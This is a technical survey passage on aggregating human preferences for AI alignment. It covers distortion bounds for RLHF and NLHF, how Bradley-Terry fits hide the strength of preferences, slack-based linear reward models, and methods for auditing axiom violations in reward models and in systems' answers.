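People have a much stronger motive to misreport their preferences when they have a stake in the result. Suppose several universities give feedback on a chatbot that recommends courses. Each wants it to feature its own courses and can guess that the others want the same for theirs. Companies and campaign groups that rate a public chatbot's answers could also coordinate their ratings. For paid annotators, haste may be a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent haste, because an annotator who can't gain by lying can still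 save time by guessing.

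## How much welfare a method can lose

Knowing that a method fails an axiom isn't enough to tell how much welfare people lose. A method that breaks Condorcet consistency may replace the majority's choice with a response that people like almost as much, or with one they like far less. Some researchers therefore bound the loss, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did for strategyproof methods. Researchers usually measure welfare as average utility, also called utilitarian welfare, but pairwise comparisons don't determine it.

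### Why win rates hide strength of feeling

Suppose each annotator $i$ has a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry (BT) model:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big).$$

The inverse temperature $\eta$ measures how reliably annotators' choices follow their utilities. At $\eta = 4$, an annotator picks the better of two responses 98.2% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap, and 74.1% of the time if they differ by 0.263.

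Suppose one third of annotators value $y$ at 1 and $z$ at 0, while two thirds value $y$ at 0 and $z$ at 0.263. The first group prefers $y$ 98.2% of the time and the second 25.9%, so the overall win rate of $y$ is 50%, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. Yet $y$ has an average utility of 0.333 and $z$ only 0.175, an advantage of about 0.16 for $y$. Swapping the utilities of the two responses would give $z$ the advantage and leave the win rate at 50%, so more labels on this pair can't show which response is better on average.

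This happens because the logistic curve flattens as gaps widen. The smaller group's gap is 3.8 times as large as the larger group's, but it moves the group's choices only twice as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that every nonlinear link between utilities and choices creates this problem, even with one prompt and two responses.

The model also treats more consistent choices as evidence of stronger preferences. Suppose two people care equally about a choice, but one picks the better response 95% of the time and the other, who is distracted, picks it 75% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.9 and 1.1, so a shared $\eta$ implies that the first person cares 2.7 times as much.

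### Distortion

Even if a method can't identify the best response, it might always find a fairly good one. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} \mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(f)}.$$

A distortion of 1 means that the method loses no welfare, and a distortion of 2 means that it always achieves at least half of the maximum possible welfare.

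Social choice theorists have studied distortion since 2006, mostly for voters with firm rankings. In that setting, the Borda rule and every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, because a slight preference counts as much as an intense one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to alignment and assumed BT choices instead of firm rankings. The noise in these choices helps because an annotator who barely cares will often pick the response they like less. Their model covers a single prompt, with unlimited anonymous comparisons and pairs drawn independently from a distribution $D$.

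They first prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The proof extends the example above to many responses. A small group values one response, $a$, at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values $a$ at 0 and the others at a small number $\varepsilon$. The group sizes are such that $a$ wins exactly half its comparisons, and the other responses tie with one another because each annotator values them equally. Every win rate is then 50%, whichever of the $m$ responses plays the part of $a$. A method that sees only these data must, for at least one choice of $a$, give it a probability of at most $1/m$. With many responses, it therefore delivers little more than the average utility of the others.

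At $\eta = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the small group is 2% of the population. Response $a$ has an average utility of 0.0203 and the others have 0.0098. The ratio is 2.07, almost exactly the bound.

### Guarantees for NLHF and RLHF

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which produces a maximal lottery, matches this lower bound. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\eta/4$. For gaps between −1 and 0, it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope $\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12$. Averaging over annotators gives

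$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(z).$$

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. When $y$ is NLHF's response and $z$ is the best policy's, the left side is therefore at least zero on average. So the best policy's average utility is at most $\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-1/2}$ times NLHF's, which equals the lower bound.

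RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the Borda winner, and a high Borda score shows only that a response does well against the responses in $D$. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, once to the Borda winner and once to the best response, so their upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of the one for NLHF. They also prove that RLHF's distortion is strictly higher than NLHF's at every $\eta$ and is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

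We can interpret these bounds in practical terms by translating $\eta$ into an error rate, which is how often an annotator chooses a response worth 0 over one worth 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to three possible error rates.

| Error rate at the widest gap | $\eta$ | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | between 1.55 and 1.89 |
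| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | between 5.15 and 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 1% rate as an illustration and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee, meaning that NLHF always delivers at least 43% of the best average utility. But they don't estimate $\eta$ from real annotators, and the guarantee disappears as annotators become perfectly consistent.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because the method has to learn the win rate of every pair. With 1,000 equally common responses, a given pair appears about twice in a million random comparisons, so the error term becomes small only with many millions of comparisons. A deployed model has to generalise across prompts and responses instead, which the theorem doesn't cover.

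### How the choice of pairs can mislead a penalised policy

With a KL penalty, the trained policy can't move freely to the best response, so it matters whether the reward model correctly ranks the responses that remain within reach. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in $\eta$. (They limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it, but show that the two versions are equivalent.)

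A smaller version of their construction, at the 1% error rate, has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose 4% of annotators value $b$ at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while the remaining 96% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0.

| Response | Average utility | Win rate against $c$ | Win rate against the other of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.21 | 4.6% | 70% |
| $b$ | 0.04 | 4.9% | 30% |
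| $c$ | 0.96 | – | – |

Response $b$ does slightly better than $a$ against $c$ because a few annotators strongly prefer $b$. If $c$ makes up 99% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest, comparisons with $c$ dominate the Borda score, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. This does no harm without a penalty, since $c$ has both the highest reward and the highest utility. But if the base policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and $c$ so rarely that the KL limit keeps it rare, RLHF shifts towards $b$, whose average utility is less than a fifth of $a$'s. As $\eta$ grows, an ever smaller minority can put $b$ ahead, so the ratio grows exponentially.

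The same result follows even if the developer samples responses uniformly, as long as the set contains many copies of $c$.

NLHF avoids the mistake because its game is between policies that satisfy the KL limit. Those policies mostly produce $a$ and $b$, so the 70% win rate decides the outcome. NLHF's bound doesn't depend on the base policy, the KL limit or the distribution of pairs. With a penalty instead of a limit, though, the bound compares NLHF only with policies that are no further from the base policy than its own. If a heavy penalty keeps NLHF close to a poor base policy, the guarantee can hold while the answers remain poor.

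How much this counts against RLHF depends on where a developer gets the comparisons. In Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline, contractors ranked responses generated by the model being trained, which should limit the mismatch. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses has less protection. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when $D$ equals the base policy, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) predicts that Borda will do better when there is no strong mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up this question in a follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, where they analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and describe it in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the one by Gölz and colleagues. The exponential bound is best read as a warning about mismatched data,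 not as a verdict on RLHF in general.

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any fixed $\eta$, even without a KL penalty. The proof uses a long chain of responses and three equal groups of annotators. Each new response gives no utility to the group that liked the previous one most and slightly more to the other two groups, but their combined gain is smaller than the first group's loss. At $\eta = 4$, the first step lowers the average utility from 0.333 to 0.328, but the new response wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the old one. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, BT fits each of these narrow wins and gives the last response the highest reward, even though its average utility is close to zero when the chain is long enough.

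This also matters for public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, ranked models with a BT fit and compared new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, though they don't show that this has happened.

### When a low ratio and an axiom disagree

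An axiom that forbids choosing a Condorcet loser, a response that loses a majority vote against every other, can reduce welfare, even though few people would object to it. If we raise $\varepsilon$ slightly in the lower-bound example, $a$ becomes a Condorcet loser while still having twice the average utility of any other response. Gölz and colleagues use this to extend the lower bound to annotators who supply several comparisons each. With several comparisons, a method could in principle find $a$ from patterns within each person's answers, but any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most $1/m$, as RLHF and NLHF do, still incurs the welfare loss.

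A method with a better worst-case ratio can still do worse on a particular profile. In the running example, with $\eta = 4$, suppose the 60% who rank the responses A, B, C value them at 1, 0.4 and 0, while the 40% who rank them B, C, A value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. A wins 56% of comparisons with B and 64% with C, so NLHF always gives A, as Condorcet consistency requires. B wins 85% of comparisons with C and has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a penalty gives B. The average utility is 0.64 for B and 0.60 for A, so RLHF does slightly better for these annotators, even though it fails Condorcet consistency and has the weaker worst-case guarantee.

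Proportionality can conflict with low distortion too. In the earlier example with ten favourites and one compromise, random dictatorship gives every group its share but yields much lower average utility than the compromise. NLHF chooses the compromise, but it fails proportionality.

The ratio has a weakness, because it depends on where zero utility lies. In the lower-bound example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the method loses half the achievable utility, but that is only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the larger group valued $a$ at 0.99 and the other responses at 1. The group's choices and the absolute loss would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.07 to 1.01. A developer who cares about the size of the loss should therefore also look at the difference in average utility.

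### What richer questions can reveal

With enough comparisons from each person, a developer could estimate everyone's utilities separately and average them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when utilities are linear in fixed features, averaging people's parameter vectors and multiplying the average by a large enough number brings the model as close as desired to the highest average welfare. But this method needs many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one.

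Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding options, including the second comparison per annotator mentioned earlier, which can reveal the population's mix of preferences. For linear rewards, Chidambaram and co-authors proved a result of this kind for annotators who choose with BT noise, and Luise Ge and co-authors proved one for annotators with firm preferences. Knowing the mix, developers could pursue aims other than maximizing average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid large inequalities would choose the first, and would need more than one comparison per person to identify it.

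In the example at the start of this section, if every annotator independently judges the choice between $y$ and $z$ twice, 73% give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in an indifferent population. The second answer shows that people disagree, but not which side feels more strongly, because swapping the roles of $y$ and $z$ would also give 73%. A third answer shows which side does, because 33% choose $y$ all three times in the original population and 27% in the swapped one. The theorems need only two comparisons because the linear model connects answers about different pairs. If that model is wrong, the recovered preferences may be wrong too.

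Asking for the best of three responses can also help. In the earlier pet example with "dog", "cat" and "feline", every pairwise win rate is 50%, as it would be for three unrelated animals with equal support. But when people choose from all three words, "dog" gets half the choices and each synonym gets a quarter, whereas three unrelated animals would get a third each. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors showing that best-of-three choices make a population's utilities almost completely identifiable, under conditions on how those utilities vary. The developer must fit a model that allows for such patterns, because Xu and colleagues found that the standard model handles the extra choices incorrectly.

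The time an annotator takes to choose between two responses can indicate how strong the preference is, which a label alone doesn't record, and collecting it requires no extra questions. Time is a rough signal, however, because a slow answer may mean that the responses were long, and a fast one may mean that the annotator didn't read them.

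## Measuring violations on data and judging how much they matter

The theorems don't establish how often violations occur. To find out how often a particular reward model goes against its annotators, a developer can turn the axioms into counts:

1. Ask several annotators to label every pair of responses, and store each label separately.
2. List the pairs on which all of them agree, and the pairs on which more than half do.
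3. Score both responses in each pair with the reward model, and work out what share of each list it reverses.
4. Compare those shares with what sampling error alone would produce.

Few public datasets allow even the first step. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets that could support this kind of comparison. In PRISM, each conversation has a single participant, so no two people judge the same pair. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, without annotators' identities. MultiPref is more useful because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.

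### How much a few labels prove

Suppose 80% of a large population prefers one response to another. Five randomly chosen annotators will all pick the popular response with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so about a third of such pairs would appear on the unanimous list even though one person in five disagrees. Even if 45% of the population disagreed, five annotators would all side with the majority about 5% of the time. Ruling out dissent of 10% or more at the same 5% level takes 29 matching labels.

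A unanimous sample is much better evidence of which response most people prefer. In the 80/20 population, five annotators are about a thousand times as likely to all prefer the popular response as to all prefer the other one.

Narrow majorities are less reliable. If the population splits 60 to 40, a panel of five will prefer the less popular response 32% of the time. A reward model that matched the population on every such pair would seem to violate 32% of the recorded majorities, and a second, independent panel of five would contradict 43% of them. A developer can hold back some annotators' labels to measure how often people contradict one another, and judge the reward model against that rate.

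A reversal can correct an error in the labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with an example in which a single reward does explain people's preferences. With ten responses and five labels per pair, 45 labels bear directly on each response's reward, but the recorded majority on a pair depends on only five. When the fitted reward contradicts a 3–2 majority, the reward is often more accurate. This argument fails if the population's preferences contain a Condorcet cycle, because pooling labels across pairs then overrides majorities that exist in the population.

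The result also depends on who labels the pairs. Jha found that the two experts and the two crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where each pair of annotators agreed internally. All four people gave the same verdict, counting agreed ties, on only about 21% of the full dataset. The rule for resolving ties and split panels matters even more. Across all the comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule, so an auditor should choose it before counting.

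### Slack as a distance from the axioms

If a linear reward reverses some unanimous pairs, the developer will want to know whether another linear reward could have respected them all. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, by Soumya Nasipuri, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Sanjukta Roy, addresses this by giving each response its own correction, called slack:

$$r(y) = \langle\theta, x_y\rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

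With enough slack a reward can produce any ranking, so the useful quantity is the smallest total that satisfies the axioms. A linear program finds it:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon}\ \sum_y |\varepsilon_y| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\theta, x_y-x_z\rangle + \varepsilon_y-\varepsilon_z \ge \eta$$

for every pair in which a majority prefers $y$ to $z$. The margin $\eta$ is the smallest gap that counts as a preference, and each parameter in $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1.

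In the earlier example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, suppose every annotator ranks the middle one first and the one at 0 last. No linear reward can rank the middle response first. The least total slack needed is $1.5\eta$, all of it on the middle response, with $\theta = \eta/2$. With the slack added, the three rewards are $0$, $2\eta$ and $\eta$.

If the least slack is zero, some linear reward satisfies every listed preference by the full margin. Positive slack is harder to interpret because the margin may be too large for the features. The paper therefore gives an exact test. No linear reward fits if and only if some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the difference vectors $x_y - x_z$ equal zero. In the example, preferring the middle response to the one at 2 gives the difference −1, and preferring the one at 2 to the one at 0 gives 2. With weights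 of 2 and 1, these differences sum to zero, so no linear reward fits both preferences.

Majorities that form a cycle can't all be satisfied, even with slack, so the program orders the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drops the verdicts that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, for the same reason that the Copeland rule respects unanimity. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it stays first. The corrected reward therefore satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and Condorcet consistency on every profile.

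A new response has no correction and gets the linear part alone, which minimising slack can leave in poor shape. In one of the paper's examples, a single annotator ranks four responses placed at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a line. The program chooses a negative $\theta$, whose linear part reverses four of the six pairs, although any positive $\theta$ would reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair on which the linear part falls short of the margin:

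$$\sum_y |\varepsilon_y| + \lambda \sum_{(y,z)} \max\big(0,\ \eta-\langle\theta,x_y-x_z\rangle\big).$$

In the same example, $\lambda = 30$ makes $\theta$ positive and raises the total slack from 3.03 to 4.95. Counting reversed pairs directly would be more exact but is too slow at scale.

For $m$ responses, the least slack without the penalty is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. This is the cost of setting $\theta$ to zero and using the corrections alone to space the responses $\eta$ apart. With the penalty, total slack can rise, but never above

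$$\big(\eta+\Delta\sqrt d\big)\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two responses in a listed pair. The paper also constructs cases that need at least half of $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. In these cases all the annotators agree, but the responses lie so close together that no permitted linear reward can separate any two by more than half the margin. High slack is therefore a sign that the features suit the preferences badly, which can happen without any disagreement among people.

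### What the experiments found

The main experiment uses data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground. Each member of a five-person group ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these elections at a time and used a sentence encoder to represent each statement by 768 features. They then compared the linear part of their penalised program with a linear Bradley-Terry (BT) fit.

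BT reversed 17.51% of the majority preferences and the new method reversed 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% relative to BT's rate, though the paper calls it a 16.12% reduction. On unanimous pairs, BT reversed 2.24% and the new method reversed 0.44%.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with fewer features, keeping only the directions in which the statements varied most. The last column below shows the least total slack divided by the margin. If the linear part contributed nothing, each election would need up to four margins of slack, or 2,000 in all.

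| Features | All pairs reversed, new method | All pairs reversed, BT | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | Unanimous pairs reversed, BT | Least slack, in margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 207 |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 787 |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 1,120 |
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 1,260 |

The new method's large advantage appears only with all 768 features. At 150 features, the gap is about two percentage points, and BT reverses fewer unanimous pairs, probably because it counts every vote, whereas the program ignores the size of each majority and gives a 5–0 verdict no more influence than a 3–2 verdict. The deployed part is a linear C1 rule, so it can't guarantee unanimity.

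The comparison favours the new method in other ways. Its penalty targets the same pairs that the experiment counts, while BT is trained to predict individual votes. The BT fit also restricted every parameter to between −1 and 1 and ran for at most 100 iterations, so some of its errors may come from the fitting procedure. BT trained on majority verdicts would have been a fairer baseline.

More importantly, the researchers measured these rates on the same pairs they used to fit the reward. With 768 parameters for 500 elections, a linear reward can fit quirks of particular statements that won't recur. Reversals rose sharply when the researchers removed the 268 least variable directions, which is consistent with this. Fitting the reward to 400 elections and testing it on the other 100 would give a better estimate. Refitting after shuffling each group's rankings would show how low the rate can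 go by chance.

The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. That is more agreement than chance would produce, since five people ranking at random would agree on a pair only 6% of the time. But we would see the same share of unanimous pairs if the wider population split 76 to 24 on every pair. The 2.24% is how often a view shared by five people was reversed, and the wider population may not have been unanimous.

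In simulations with 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, the new method again reversed the fewest pairs, and its advantage over BT grew as the annotators' rankings diverged.

### Auditing the whole system

Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring axiom violations in a system's answers instead of its rewards. They treat the AI system as a function that takes a prompt and the stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an outcome. They argue that perfect guarantees are unrealistic for a complex system with random outputs, so an auditor should count how often the system violates each axiom. Their conceptual paper contains no experiments.

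To test participation on the chatbot that recommends university courses, the auditor would run the same prompt with and without one university's input and check which answer that university prefers. (The paper's formula for this axiom mistakenly swaps the two outcomes.) A chatbot that ignored every stakeholder would fail about half of these comparisons by chance, because each answer would be equally likely to be the better one. The auditor should therefore average over many runs and compare the failure rate with 50%.

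Unanimity is harder to audit because a prompt has too many possible answers to check. Bachmann and colleagues suggest two approaches, one of which is to sample alternative answers and count how often everyone prefers one of them to the actual answer. The resulting rate depends on how many alternatives the auditor samples. If each alternative has a 1% chance of being unanimously preferred, sampling one finds a violation 1% of the time, and sampling a hundred finds at least one 63% of the time.

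The other approach, which they consider more practical, compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores the stakeholders. If everyone prefers the second answer, collecting their input has made things worse. For preference-based training, the natural equivalent is to compare the trained model's answers with the base policy's. This test is easy to run but lenient, since a system can pass it even when everyone would prefer some other answer.

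Both approaches need to predict which answer each stakeholder prefers, so prediction errors will look like violations or hide real ones. Bachmann and colleagues also warn that the measures depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and call for benchmarks. They suggest looking at sequences of answers too, because leaving a university out of one answer may be reasonable, but leaving it out every time it offers a suitable course is unfair.

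### Which reversals matter

Counting every reversal equally gives a near-tie the same weight as a serious mistake. In the closed-form policy with $\beta = 5$, a reward gap of 0.01 in the wrong direction raises the odds of the worse response by 5%, while a gap of 1 multiplies them by 148. The harm also depends on how often the policy produces those responses. A developer could weight each reversal by its effect on the policy's probabilities, which would rank the worst cases first.

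The subject of the disagreement matters too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of comparisons on which annotators disagreed. Common causes included answer length, format and personal taste. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, including which of two ways of refusing was better. If a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that only two of five annotators preferred, this matters little when they disagreed about bullet points, but it deserves a closer look when they disagreed about whether to refuse a medical question.

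Separating such disagreements from mistakes takes more than a few labels per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate-speech labels from three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean only that one person misread the post. Removing careless annotators may not help much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgments varied within a theme and compared this with a random baseline for that annotator. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline, but consistency varied gradually, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

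Asking some annotators the same question again gives a direct estimate of noise. If people have firm preferences but mislabel 10% of pairs at random, their two answers will match 82% of the time. If annotators agree with their own earlier answers more often than with one another's, at least some of the disagreement between them reflects real differences in preference.

Even rare violations of unanimity deserve attention because each one goes against the strongest consensus the data can contain, as Halpern and colleagues argue. Reversing a 3–2 majority is much weaker evidence of a fault.

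### How much training still relies on pooled comparisons

How much these results matter also depends on where a developer's preference labels come from. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the model's training text. Such data can come from people or from a language model that compares responses in their place. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers.

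Written principles also play a large part. Anthropic says that, after pretraining, it trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. Other companies may combine human labels and written principles differently.

If many people supply the labels and a reward model pools them, all the earlier results apply where their assumptions hold. If a language model labels responses according to a constitution, people's disagreements have to be settled earlier, when someone writes the constitution. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is a product of aggregation, and that applying it still takes discretion when principles conflict. In that case, proportionality and strategyproofness apply to the drafting, because the labelling model has no stake in the outcome.

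The results about fitting a reward still apply to AI labels. Near-duplicate responses can shift a BT fit whether humans or AIs compare them, and a limit on the parameters can make a linear reward contradict even a single consistent annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy's work on unanimity is especially relevant because it treats each principle as a voter. Their model fits some constitutions better than others, though. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude's constitution requires the model to follow certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. A hard constraint works as a veto, so a rule that gives every principle one vote would misrepresent it.

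AI labels also have their own errors. Jha had three openly available language models judge MultiPref comparisons, and they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. An audit should therefore present each pair in both orders. All three models also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so auditors who replace people with a model still need to consider whose preferences the labels reflect.

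When a program can check an answer, for example by running tests on generated code, the reward needs no preference labels, so there are no votes to aggregate. Adding this reward to a learned one does require aggregation, because someone must decide how much weight to give a passed test when annotators dislike the answer.
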